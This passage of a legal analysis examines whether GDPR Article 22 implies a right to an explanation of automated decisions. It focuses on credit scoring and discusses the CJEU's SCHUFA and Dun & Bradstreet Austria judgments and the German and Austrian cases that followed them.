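Even a full list of features and weights can leave a person without a reason they could dispute. Some systems combine so many variables that the resulting features lose their ordinary meaning. Others might rely on strange correlations, such as spelling mistakes as a sign of being overweight, or the length of a screen name as a sign of creditworthiness. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell thought that someone could contest a refusal based on low income without knowing why the system treats income as relevant. Their example was an applicant with inaccurate or incomplete financial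 data. Contesting the decision without that explanation works for this applicant, but not for someone whose data are correct and who objects to the weight the lender gives them.

The information an applicant needs varies even more when she alleges illegality. If she thinks the lender had no valid exception under Article 22(2), she needs to know which exception it relied on, but not the scoring rule. If she suspects that it used her health data without consent, she needs to know what kinds of data it used and where they came from. Discrimination, as in Goodman and Flaxman's simulation, may be visible only in the results for other applicants, whose data the lender cannot simply hand over. A group may be better placed to make that complaint, and *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for several versions of a group right to contest AI systems.

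The second step of the inference therefore holds for some challenges but not others. Its defenders can reasonably reply that a person often cannot tell which kind of challenge she has until she has seen the reasons. The applicant who asks for a new look may have a decisive complaint about her data, and without an explanation she can still contest the decision but cannot sensibly choose how.

### From a need for reasons to a duty to give them

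Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell accepted that reasons would help people contest decisions but denied that controllers must therefore provide them. They stressed that the GDPR does not explicitly link explaining a decision to contesting it, although an earlier draft of the information duties had referred to the whole of Article 22. On their reading, controllers need not even tell people that they have a right to contest. They took the duty in Article 12 to facilitate the use of data subjects' rights to mean practical arrangements, such as an online form, a timely reply and access to someone who can change the decision, with people left to build their own case. They argued that explanations would appear in the binding text if the legislators had meant them to be a precondition for contesting.

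The abandoned draft is evidence about Articles 13 to 15, but weaker evidence about Article 22(3), whose open list of safeguards could include reasons without any cross-reference. The narrow reading also awkwardly gives people a binding right that controllers need not tell them about. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell thought this omission looked intentional and wanted the law to correct it, but it could equally suggest that the drafters were careless with their cross-references. The Court of Justice has since read Article 15 together with Article 22(3) despite the missing cross-reference.

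Sarra answered the argument from silence with the principle that if a literal reading of one provision would deprive another of meaning, lawyers should prefer a reading that keeps both useful. On that reading, the right to contest implicitly includes an explanation, because people need one to use the right. As Sarra put it, "arguments need knowledge, and knowledge needs information". EU courts often reason in this way. But the principle supports only as much disclosure as the right needs to have some effect, and the right has some effect, though a weak one, if a person can demand a new review and correct her data without being given reasons.

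He held that nobody can define a valid explanation in advance. The weights in a neural network show how it reached a result but not why the result is justified, and a person who accepts the result has no claim to a detailed account of either. In his view, the controller must explain the result only if the person contests it, and the content of the explanation depends on what she disputes. An applicant who questions her recorded income might need that figure and its effect on her score, while one who calls the lender's rule unfair would need the lender's reasons for it.

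The argument seems circular if a person must contest a decision to get the reasons for it but needs those reasons to contest it. This problem is avoided if she can contest the decision in stages. She writes that she disagrees, the controller gives its reasons, and she then states her grounds. Article 22(3) does not prevent this, because it does not require her to give grounds at the outset. On this version of the argument, the controller owes her reasons only once she has contested the decision, and must give them before it rules on her challenge.

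Bayamlıoğlu, in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2022), derived the duty to explain from due process, the principle that people are owed a fair procedure when others make decisions about them. He treated the right to contest as the core remedy in Article 22 and divided the transparency requirements built into it into two layers. The first is information that people can understand, which they get mainly through Articles 13, 14 and 15. This layer is limited because some models are too complex to describe in this way and companies have reasons to protect their secrets and the integrity of their systems. The second layer consists of measures that depend less on the data subject's understanding, including more interpretable model designs, institutional oversight and technical scrutiny of the algorithm. He set out four regulatory options that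 combine the two layers.

A right to contest a decision may not imply a duty to explain it to the person affected, because the controller might disclose the basis of the decision to someone else. For example, if an independent examiner can inspect a lender's whole system, a loan applicant's challenge may succeed even if the lender never shows her the full scoring rule. This suits a complaint about discrimination better than one about a mistaken entry in her records, which perhaps only the applicant would recognise.

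Neither layer helps if even the controller cannot find out why its system reached a result. Sarra thought it made no sense to impose a duty that controllers could not fulfil, although he expected them to justify choosing an opaque tool. Bayamlıoğlu took a stricter view in his 2018 chapter, writing that if those responsible cannot meet the demands of a contest, their decisions may be unlawful for that reason alone, or at least ethically questionable.

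### Effective judicial protection

Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy before a court to anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated. The Charter ranks above ordinary EU legislation, so courts must interpret the GDPR in line with it. The Court of Justice faced the problem of opaque systems in June 2022 in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), which mainly concerned the legality of a directive on passenger name records, the data that airlines hold about bookings. As Kuşkonmaz explains in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, authorities process these data, partly by automated means, to fight terrorism and serious crime.

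The directive allowed authorities to screen passengers against "pre-determined" criteria, and the Court held that this wording ruled out self-learning systems that change their criteria without human review. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court also noted that the opacity of these systems might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, and that using them could therefore deprive people of their right to an effective remedy under Article 47.

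The Court also accepted disclosure in stages. During the administrative procedure, authorities need not reveal the screening criteria, but the passenger must be able to understand how they work so that she can decide whether to go to court. If she does, the judges must be able to examine the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria. She must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk.

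The judgment strongly supports the inference, since the Court treated unintelligible decisions as an obstacle to a remedy. Its reasoning does not transfer directly to Article 22(3), because the passengers faced public authorities and Article 47 concerns remedies before a court, whereas a rejected borrower contests the decision before the lender. But she may also sue the lender, and she can hardly judge whether that is worthwhile without some idea of why it refused her. On systems that nobody can explain, the judgment is closer to Bayamlıoğlu than to Sarra. An order to explain such systems would achieve nothing, and the Court excluded their use instead.

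Article 47 applies more directly when courts themselves use profiling software. In *Explaining and Contesting Judicial Profiling Systems*, Metikos (2024) argued that a right to an explanation can enable litigants to contest such systems, but that technical opacity, concerns about the systems' integrity and other people's private interests can hinder this.

Ljungholm (2026) used the Charter to criticise the GDPR, arguing that EU legislation is legally deficient to the extent that it falls short of the rights to dignity, non-discrimination and an effective remedy. On this account, the people most at risk from automated decisions have protections that are hard to invoke and even harder to enforce. A court that agreed could leave the legislation in force. It would first look for an interpretation of Article 22 that complies with the Charter, and the phrase "suitable measures" could be read to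 include giving reasons.

Other recent studies start from the link between contesting and explaining and examine what kind of explanation would suffice. State and colleagues showed legal experts several computer-generated explanations of a bank's automated loan decision, collecting nine valid questionnaires and conducting six interviews. The explanations were hard to understand and lacked information. The experts' views on whether the explanations complied with the GDPR were closely connected to whether people could use them to exercise their rights. Because the sample is small and the study assumed that contesting requires some transparency, it cannot prove that the law requires it. It suggests, however, that many lawyers would judge an explanation by its use in a dispute.

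In *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, Mike (2026) considered explainable AI legally necessary for contesting a decision, but insufficient without genuine human oversight and a right to challenge the result. Drawing on national cases, he concluded that human review amounts to rubber-stamping if the reviewer has no criteria for interpreting the software's output or no authority to depart from it. This supports a duty to find out the reasons even when the applicant could contest the decision without them, because a loan officer who does not know why the software refused an application cannot tell whether the applicant's objection is right.

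## SCHUFA: when a credit score is itself a decision

A person contests a solely automated decision with the controller that made it, but in consumer lending it can be hard to tell who that was. A credit agency calculates a score and sends it to a bank, which then refuses the customer credit. If only the bank's refusal counts as a decision, the agency owes the customer neither the safeguards in Article 22(3) nor information about the logic involved, even if its score determined the outcome. The Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, its first judgment on Article 22.

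### The refused loan

In July 2018 a woman in Germany, whom the Court calls OQ, applied to TeamBank for a 5,000-euro loan. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the credit agency SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as a "significantly increased to high risk". The bank refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments.

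A SCHUFA score estimates the probability that someone will meet a payment obligation. SCHUFA assigns the person to a group of people with similar characteristics and predicts that she will behave as the group did. Someone who has always paid her debts can get a poor score because similar people did not pay theirs.

OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method in broad terms, but refused to say which elements it had used or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint in June 2020. She challenged the rejection in the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice in October 2021.

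SCHUFA's defence had some force, since it could not make the bank lend or refuse. The bank had its own defence. According to Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*, a bank employee made the final decision, and companies had generally assumed that human involvement at this step kept them outside Article 22. If both defences had succeeded, nobody would have counted as taking an automated decision about OQ.

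### How the Court applied Article 22(1)

The Court of Justice divided Article 22(1) into three conditions, which concern the existence of a decision, its automation and its effects.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court read the word broadly, because Article 22(1) also covers acts that have no legal effects but affect a person to a similar degree, and because under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". It concluded that the result of a creditworthiness calculation can be a decision.

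The Court spent little time on automation, since nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and the Wiesbaden court's question already described the score as automated. Because the Court was examining the score itself, it did not matter whether a bank employee later read the file.

In assessing the score's effects, the Court of Justice relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. It held that automated scoring by a credit agency is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. Elsewhere in the judgment, it described such a score as playing "a determining role". The two phrases are not quite equivalent, because a bank can give a score a lot of weight and still let a good income outweigh it. German courts have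 since disagreed about how decisive the score must be.

The Court also argued against a narrower reading because of its consequences. If scoring were only preparation for the bank's decision, the restrictions and safeguards in Article 22 would not apply to the agency. The applicant would also be unable to get "meaningful information about the logic involved", because the agency would not have to provide it and the bank generally would not have it.

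This is a good reason for reading "decision" broadly, although the Court could have closed the information gap in another way. Articles 13 to 15 require information about the logic "at least" in the cases that Article 22 covers, which leaves room for a duty to explain other kinds of profiling. Mike reports that national courts disagree about whether Article 15(1)(h) imposes such a duty. But that duty would have given OQ only information, and she could contest the score under Article 22(3) only if it was a decision.

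### A prohibition in principle

Before SCHUFA, most scholars and regulators read Article 22(1) as a prohibition. A minority, which Mike says includes Tosoni and Thouvenin, thought it gave people a right they had to invoke. The Court sided with the majority, calling the provision "a prohibition in principle" and holding that nobody has to invoke a breach individually. It gave little reasoning beyond the structure of the article, which allows solely automated decisions only under the exceptions in paragraph 2.

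The difference matters a great deal in credit scoring, because people rarely know that an agency is about to score them in time to object. On the Court's reading, the agency needs a valid exception before it calculates a score that a lender will draw on strongly. A supervisory authority can also act without a complaint.

The contract exception did not apply to SCHUFA, because OQ wanted a contract with the bank, not SCHUFA. Without her explicit consent, SCHUFA needed an authorising law, and the Wiesbaden court found only one candidate, section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act. That section allowed businesses to use a score if the underlying data were demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method and included more than addresses. It also restricted which unpaid debts could count.

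The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about section 31 because it regulated only the use of scores, whereas SCHUFA produced them. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden judges but warned that without a valid law, SCHUFA would automatically breach the prohibition. It also held that national legislators cannot authorise profiling that violates the GDPR's general principles, or fix in advance the outcome of balancing agencies' interests against those of consumers.

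The Court also dealt with decisions authorised by law, which Article 22(3) does not cover. It used recital 71 to hold that the authorising law must itself provide at least the three safeguards that Article 22(3) names. The same sentence of the recital mentions an explanation, which the Court left out of its list. Not much follows from the omission, since nobody had asked the Court about explanations and the list was again a minimum. But in 2023 the Court had not yet connected explaining a decision with contesting it, which it later did in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

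### Whom to contest the score with

When the score is itself the decision, the applicant must contest it with SCHUFA, where someone with the authority to change the score has to consider her objections. SCHUFA also holds the data, criteria and weights she needs to know.

But SCHUFA cannot grant the loan. Suppose a bank refuses everyone with a score below 90%, and an applicant has 86% because of someone else's unpaid bill. SCHUFA can find the bill and correct the score, but it may not know the bank's cut-off, and the bank does not know why her score was 86%. After the correction she still has to go back to the bank, and the judgment does not oblige it to reconsider. She can contest the refusal as a separate automated decision if the bank's software issued it without meaningful human involvement, but Article 22 gives her no rights against the bank if an employee really weighed her application.

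*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), a comment on the German litigation, describes how banks used to refer refused customers to SCHUFA, which replied that it had supplied only a non-binding probability. Since the 2023 judgment, SCHUFA can no longer give that answer if the bank drew strongly on the score. But the customer has to show that the bank did so, and the evidence is inside the bank. SCHUFA could now answer that the bank must have had other reasons, and the customer would have no way of checking.

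### How courts have applied "draws strongly"

German courts disagreed about how much the customer had to prove. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes several regional courts that asked for little:

- In May 2024 the court in Leipzig held that an abstract risk of a decisive influence was enough, and prohibited SCHUFA from automatically calculating and passing on scores.
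- In March 2025 the court in Bamberg inferred the influence from the commercial use of the scores and from letters that banks had written. It awarded the claimant 1,000 euros.
- In April 2025 the court in Bayreuth presumed that the score had been decisive and found that SCHUFA had not rebutted this. It awarded 3,000 euros for several violations.

SCHUFA said it would appeal against all three judgments. The higher regional courts (OLG) were stricter. OLG Nürnberg held in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) that a mere possibility of influence was not enough, and that there was no automated decision where the score was one criterion among several and the recipient had real discretion. In *Kein Anspruch auf Unterlassung der Erstellung automatisiert verarbeiteter Scorewerte* (2025), OLG München refused a request to stop SCHUFA from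 producing scores at all, because a score that no third party sees does not affect anyone.

The Munich ruling seems sound, because Article 22 requires a significant effect. The demand for detailed proof is less convincing, because customers need evidence that only the lender has. This partly reopens the gap that the Court of Justice wanted to close. According to PayTechLaw, the higher courts also pointed out that German law requires lenders to consider income, assets and other circumstances. But a bank can consider all of these and still refuse every applicant below a certain score.

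The Wiesbaden court decided OQ's case on 19 November 2025, more than seven years after the bank had refused her. TeamBank said it obtained a SCHUFA score for every application but weighed it alongside income and existing debts. PPC Land reports that the court found the bank relied on the score enough for the score itself to count as a decision, even though other factors mattered. The bank used a scorecard made specially for this loan product, which attracted riskier borrowers, and the judges thought such a score necessarily carried substantial weight. They held that SCHUFA owed OQ an individual explanation and that the Hessian authority had to intervene, though it could choose how, and they allowed an appeal.

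On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, its highest civil court, ruled on four similar claims. SCHUFA had already given the claimants their stored data, the scores it had passed on in the previous twelve months, and the types of data used and the risk attached to each, according to Schebitz's *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (2026). The claimants wanted to know how the scores were calculated. The higher regional court in Dresden had largely agreed with them, but n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that the Federal Court of Justice set aside its judgments and that the Dresden court must hear all four cases again.

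SCHUFA has therefore won for now, but the ruling makes later claims easier to prove. According to *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026), a claimant generally has to show only that a business received her score and made an unfavourable decision at about the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive. If the Dresden court finds that the claimants are entitled to an explanation, SCHUFA will have to tell them more than it did in 2023, and the court will decide how much more.

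This is a sensible compromise between the regional and higher courts. The customer must point to an actual refusal, but she no longer needs the bank's internal records. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court also requires a link to an actual decision. The company that brought the case had asked whether it was enough that the company might have contributed to an automated decision "somehow, somewhere, at some time". In June 2026 the court restated that profiling is itself an automated decision if its result is decisive for a particular further decision (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026).

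### The new German scoring rule

The German legislature responded to the 2023 judgment by adding section 37a to the Federal Data Protection Act, which is meant to authorise the calculation of scores as well as their use. An earlier government bill lapsed, as Blasek (2025) noted, but the provision returned in a consumer credit bill and took effect on 20 November 2026.

The draft banned the use of address data altogether, whereas section 31 had banned only scores based exclusively on addresses. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) objected that leaving out statistically relevant data could make scores less accurate without protecting consumers any better, and added that the GDPR already gives people a right to information and to human intervention. Bitkom may be right about average accuracy. But someone who gets a worse score because of where she lives can't fix it by correcting her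 data, since her address is accurate, and the right to contest is of little help to her unless SCHUFA is willing to reconsider its use of addresses.

The new section may also change the legal basis for contesting a score. If SCHUFA relies on it as an authorising law, the right to challenge the score has to come from German law, not Article 22(3). While the legislation was pending, PayTechLaw considered it uncertain whether the proposal would comply with EU law.

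### Objections to the test

The most basic objection is that a score's legal status depends on what another company later does with it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, SCHUFA's score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the bank. The same score could be a decision when a lender applies a strict cut-off but only information when a landlord glances at it. Yet SCHUFA has to know whether the prohibition applies before it calculates the score.

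Advocate General Pikamäe, the Court's adviser in the case, had proposed a test that would have eased this problem by letting an agency look at how a lender usually behaves. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes his wording, which required the third party to draw strongly on the score "in accordance with consistent practice". The Court left that phrase out of its ruling. Even so, SCHUFA sells its scores for use in such decisions and can ask its customers how they use them, which a refused applicant cannot do. This argument is strongest for a lender with its own scorecard, like TeamBank, and weaker for an occasional buyer.

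Lenders may also find the test easy to avoid. PayTechLaw advises those who want to do so to show that they assess each application as a whole and give the score only a supporting role. Applicants benefit if a lender changes how it makes decisions, but not if it changes only its paperwork. The German presumption reduces the risk that only the paperwork changes, because when a refusal closely follows a score, the applicant no longer has to begin by disproving the lender's account.

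Noguera expected the reasoning in SCHUFA to affect health, insurance, housing and employment. Mike argues that several automated steps can together amount to a decision even if none would alone. He would exclude cases where a system merely fails to select someone for one transaction, but include those where it flags or downgrades a person and so affects her later opportunities. A poor credit score is a good example of such a downgrade, since other lenders may see it too.

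Hubrig criticises the 2026 ruling from the consumer's perspective. She welcomes the presumption, but objects that people can find out how SCHUFA weighs its criteria only after they have lost a loan or a flat. In her view, this turns the right of access from a way to control one's data into a way to limit damage afterwards. One could reply that Article 22 concerns decisions with significant effects, and a score has none until someone uses it. That is a fair answer to a demand for an explanation of a particular decision, but it does not fit well with the prohibition, which is supposed to protect people before a lender turns them down. Until then, a consumer can ask for her data and correct mistakes in it, but she depends on the supervisory authority to check whether SCHUFA may calculate the score at all.

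## Dun and Bradstreet Austria: the Court recognises a right to an explanation

After the SCHUFA judgment, a refused customer could often treat the credit agency as the controller that had made the decision, but it was still unclear how much the agency had to tell her. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision system works and of the result it produced about them. It also held that this right exists mainly so that they can contest the decision.

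### A good score and a refusal

A phone operator refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a contract at 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency now named Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. But the agency told CK that her credit standing was very good, and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" in calculating her score. She could not use this answer to contest the refusal, because it contained no reason to refuse her.

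Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency in 2019 but did not specify what it had to disclose. The city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, saying the agency had already done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing more since the ruling. CK sued the city, and Vienna's Administrative Court then had to determine what the ruling required the agency to disclose.

That court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed at least:

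- the personal data that the agency had turned into scoring factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

If an agency treats everyone aged 30 to 39 alike, for example, a customer who doesn't know the intervals can't tell whether a small error in her data made any difference.

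The expert also wanted CK to be able to check what the agency told her. The agency would have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Advocate General Richard de la Tour, the Court's adviser in the case, described the expert's report as requiring at least 25 comparable profiles, not anonymised. If the formula given to CK was the one in use, it should reproduce those scores too, but checking this would mean reading strangers' credit files.

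The Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the Vienna Administrative Court, asked the Court of Justice whether information is "meaningful" only if it enables a person to contest the decision "in a real, profound and promising way". It also asked whether that person must be able to verify the explanation, and what happens when verification would expose trade secrets or other people's data. The Court of Justice paused the case to await SCHUFA, then asked the Vienna court whether that ruling had answered its questions. The Vienna court replied that it had not. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht, the Federal Administrative Court, suspended another complaint about credit scoring until the Court of Justice ruled in the Vienna case.

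### From the wording to the purpose

The Court of Justice first interpreted "meaningful" by comparing the GDPR's language versions, as Selbst and Powles had done in 2017. The Dutch and Portuguese words mean useful, the Romanian word means relevant, and the Spanish and Polish words emphasise importance. The German and English words can mean both that the information is intelligible and that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic involved", it drew on the Czech and Polish versions, whose words translate as "procedure" and "principles". It concluded that the phrase covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a controller uses personal data to obtain a specific result.

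This part of the reasoning would not have been enough for CK, because a controller can describe a procedure and its principles in general terms without explaining why they led to a refusal in one person's case.

The Court then looked at the surrounding provisions. The clarity requirements of Article 12(1) also apply to Article 15, and the Court had already held in a 2023 case about copies of personal data that people must be able to fully understand what a controller sends them. The Court also read Articles 13, 14 and 15 together. Wachter and colleagues had concluded from such a reading that Article 15 requires only general information, but the Court did not.

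The purpose of the right of access was decisive in the judgment. In general, the right lets people check that their data are correct and that the controller processes them lawfully, and helps them use other rights, such as rectification, erasure and compensation. For solely automated decisions, the Court held that the "main purpose" of the information in Article 15(1)(h) is to enable people to exercise effectively their rights under Article 22(3) to express their point of view and to contest the decision. If people could not first understand the reasons for the decision, those rights would not "satisfy in full their purpose" of protecting them against the risks of automated processing.

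The words "in full" are important because they show the Court was asking whether the right would protect people as well as it is meant to. The Court did not deny that people can contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it, but this higher standard gave it a good reason to require an explanation. It left human intervention out of this passage, although Article 22(3) lists it alongside the other two rights, perhaps because a person can request it without knowing any reasons.

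Under the judgment, a refused customer can also ask for the reasons before deciding whether to contest the decision. Sarra had argued that a controller must explain its result only once someone contests it. Getting the reasons first lets the customer choose objections that address them.

### What the Court did with recital 71

The Court turned to recital 71 only at this point, and took from it that a person affected by a solely automated decision "must have the right to obtain an explanation of that decision". The recital itself uses the weaker "should", and its words "reached after such assessment" could mean that the explanation follows a human review of the case. An explanation at that stage would help someone who wants to take the controller to court, but it would come too late for her first attempt to contest the decision.

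The Court left out the recital's words about an assessment without saying why. Its version makes better sense of Article 22(3), since people need reasons most when they are preparing their objections, but it is hard to present as a simple reading of the recital. The omission matters less than it might because the Court found the right in Article 15(1)(h), which is binding, and used the recital only to choose between possible meanings of "meaningful information".

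The phrase "genuine right to an explanation" came from Richard de la Tour's opinion of September 2024. He cited Selbst and Powles for the view that courts should interpret the information "functionally", by what the person can do with it. He also cited Wachter and colleagues, Edwards and Veale, and several others, and said that their diverse positions enriched the debate, but he did not answer them individually. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc (2024) welcomed the "much awaited clarity" of his opinion before the Court gave judgment.

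The judgment rejects Wachter and colleagues' view that Article 15 requires only a system-level explanation, but it does not contradict their argument that the safeguards listed in Article 22(3) do not themselves include an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes scholars as still divided between a very limited "right to be informed" and a fully fledged "right to explanation". Despite this disagreement, the ruling binds national courts that face a similar issue, as the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states. Those courts still have considerable freedom in deciding how detailed an explanation has to be.

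### What the agency has to explain

The Court held that the controller must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, is not enough, nor is describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. The controller has this duty even if its system is complicated.

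The Court gave the example that, in a case like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. CDBF, a Swiss banking law centre, called this a good method in *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* and linked it to the proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. The Court thus suggested something close to their remedy, while rejecting their view that the GDPR did not require explanations. But it said only that a national court "could" accept such an explanation, and other forms remain possible.

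The Court was less specific about weighting than Richard de la Tour, who wanted the controller to describe its method, its criteria and their weighting so that the person could see how it had taken each piece of information into account. The judgment does not list weighting among the requirements, and the English version requires only that the person understand which data the controller used. The press release adds "and how they have been used", but it is not an official part of the ruling. It would still be odd to read the judgment as requiring only a list of data, since it grants a right to an explanation of the result, which a list would not provide.

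The expert, the Advocate General and the Court therefore ended up with different lists:

| What CK might receive | The expert | The Advocate General | The Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own data used for the score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The weight of each factor | Yes, as exact values | Yes, in terms she can understand | Not mentioned; the effect of a change in her data may be enough |
| The formula | Yes | No, though the agency may volunteer it with an explanation | Not enough by itself |
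| Other people's scores, for comparison | Yes, with their identities | Generally no, but anonymised examples could help | Only if an authority or court allows it |
| A way to check the explanation | Yes | Yes | No general right |

CK won on the principle but did not get most of what the expert had recommended. The Court's approach is better for most customers, who could do little with a formula. It is less helpful to someone who brings in a statistician to challenge the scoring method, or to an organisation that wants to test it for discrimination. Both may need the technical detail that the Court found unsuitable for an ordinary reader. The Court could have required a plain explanation for everyone and the formula for those who also ask for it. Richard de la Tour came close to this when he said that a controller may voluntarily disclose its algorithm if it also explains it.

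### Whether the explanation is true

The Vienna judges asked about verification because they saw clear signs that the agency's information was false, since a person with very good credit standing does not normally fail a check for a contract costing 10 euros a month. They argued that if people cannot verify what a controller tells them, any controller could give incorrect information and the right would be worthless.

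Richard de la Tour largely agreed. He thought the information must be complete enough for the person to check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the controller's method and its result. The Court did not adopt this. It answered a narrower question than the Vienna judges had asked, whether a person can verify the accuracy of her personal data, and held that the general right of access at the start of Article 15(1) already covers this. CK could confirm that the agency had her correct date of birth and still not know whether it had used her age in the way it said.

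The Court did address the contradiction in CK's case. If the agency had made a separate profile for the phone operator and never shown it to her, she can obtain that profile, because it is her personal data. The agency must also explain how it produced the profile and why the result differed from the one it had reported to her. This gives CK what she needs, but she noticed the problem only because the two results were so far apart. A false explanation that fits the refusal, such as a vague reference to her payment history, would not make anyone suspicious.

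Someone other than the customer therefore has to check whether an explanation is true. A supervisory authority can do this because Article 58 of the GDPR entitles it to all the information it needs for its work. The words "actually applied" give it a clear standard, since a controller that describes a procedure it did not use has not complied. Whether an authority checks will often depend on how many complaints it has to handle.

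### Trade secrets and other people's data

The agency had argued from the start that it could withhold further information to protect a trade secret. Section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act supported this argument, since people generally had no right of access where it would endanger a business or trade secret of the controller or of someone else. Austria's Supreme Court and most Austrian legal writers also regarded scoring algorithms as trade secrets.

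The Court replaced this rule with a procedure. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the supposedly protected information to the competent supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court borrowed this approach from its 2023 judgment in *Norra Stockholm Bygg*, which concerned personal data as evidence in a lawsuit. That judgment allowed full or partial disclosure to the opposing party, but only as far as an effective remedy required.

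The Austrian exclusion was incompatible with this procedure, because under it the outcome was fixed before anyone had looked at the case. In SCHUFA, the Court had already barred national legislators from predetermining the outcome in this way. According to the German blog datenschutz notizen, section 4(6) remained formally in force after the judgment, but Austrian courts and authorities may no longer apply it.

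The reasoning also affects Germany, where the Federal Court of Justice gave priority to SCHUFA's trade secrets in 2014. Blasek traces that priority to the intention of the German legislature. A German court can still find that SCHUFA's interest in secrecy outweighs a particular customer's interest in knowing a particular weight, but it can no longer assume this for every customer.

Consumer lawyers were only partly satisfied with the judgment. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) called it a first step, but objected that consumers still could not directly obtain information about how agencies weigh their data, since an authority would first decide whether they may see it. This seems too pessimistic about ordinary cases. The agency owes its explanation directly to the customer, and must send only material it claims is protected to an authority or court. Richard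 de la Tour expected such referrals to be rare, because controllers do not have to disclose their algorithms.

The criticism is stronger where an agency does claim secrecy. The customer then has to wait for a supervisory authority or court to decide, and the Court did not say when the controller must submit the material. On a literal reading, it must do so as soon as it decides that the information is protected, even if nobody has complained. An agency would more probably keep the material until a complaint or lawsuit forced it to hand it over, and many customers would have given up by then. The Vienna judges had also worried that a confidential review might deprive the customer of the details she needs to contest the decision. The Court left this to the balancing exercise and did not say whether her lawyer may see material withheld from her.

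### A right that people have to invoke

Because the Court placed the explanation in Article 15, the person has to ask for it. The Court says the data subject "may require" the controller to explain. Nothing in the judgment obliges a lender to attach reasons to a refusal, so a customer who doesn't know about Article 15 may never receive any, and the lender will have done nothing wrong under this ruling. One could argue that controllers must also explain without being asked, since the Court treats Articles 13, 14 and 15 as a whole, but a notice issued before the decision cannot explain its result.

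The Court did not hold that a decision is unlawful because the controller failed to explain it. CK can demand the explanation, complain if she does not get it, and claim compensation if the failure harmed her, but the refusal stands unless she contests it successfully. If the Court had found the duty to explain in Article 22(3), she could have argued more easily that a controller that gives no reasons lacks a safeguard it needs to automate the decision lawfully. The phrase "suitable measures" in Article 22(3) still leaves room for this argument, which the Court neither accepted nor rejected.

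In another respect, Article 15 is the better place for a right to an explanation, because it also covers decisions authorised by law, to which Article 22(3) does not apply. The Court's reasoning applies less directly to these decisions, as it refers to rights under Article 22(3). But the authorising law must give people equivalent rights, and they need an explanation just as much to use those rights.

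The right applies only to solely automated decisions, including scores that someone else draws on strongly. The Austrian ruling of June 2026, which requires a link to an actual decision, shows how restrictive this condition can be. A man asked a credit agency in April 2021 for information about his data. Two years earlier, a mail-order company had requested his score from the agency, as it did when deciding whether customers could pay by invoice or in instalments. The Federal Administrative Court ordered the agency to explain the score because such scores were a decisive factor for its business customers. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, set the order aside because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a decision about the man, or how any decision had affected him.

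The text of Article 15 supports this result because it refers to automated decision-making under Article 22, although the words "at least in those cases" would also have allowed a broader reading. The result disadvantages people who suspect that a score has harmed them but never received a clear refusal, such as a shop customer who wasn't offered payment by invoice.

### How national courts and authorities have applied the judgment

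The case went back to the Vienna court, which had to decide what the agency must tell CK. The court does not appear to have published a decision since, so it is unclear whether she ever learned why she failed the credit check.

Within two weeks of the ruling, Austria's supervisory authority sent a circular to the trade association for financial service providers. In it, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) warned that a general description of the scoring process would not be enough and that the information had to relate to the individual case. In September 2025 it applied this standard to the credit agency KSV1870, whose score had led an energy supplier to turn a customer away. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the authority also barred the agency from scoring the customer for automated decisions unless he consented.

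That decision, published by the privacy organisation noyb (2025), gave the agency four weeks to provide a complete and comprehensible explanation. The agency had to disclose the specific personal data and the mathematical and statistical principles behind the score, and explain how much each input affected the result. This is more than the Court of Justice expressly required, and closer to what the expert in CK's case had wanted, though without the formula or other customers' scores. It shows that an authority can use its discretion under the Court's ruling to benefit the customer.

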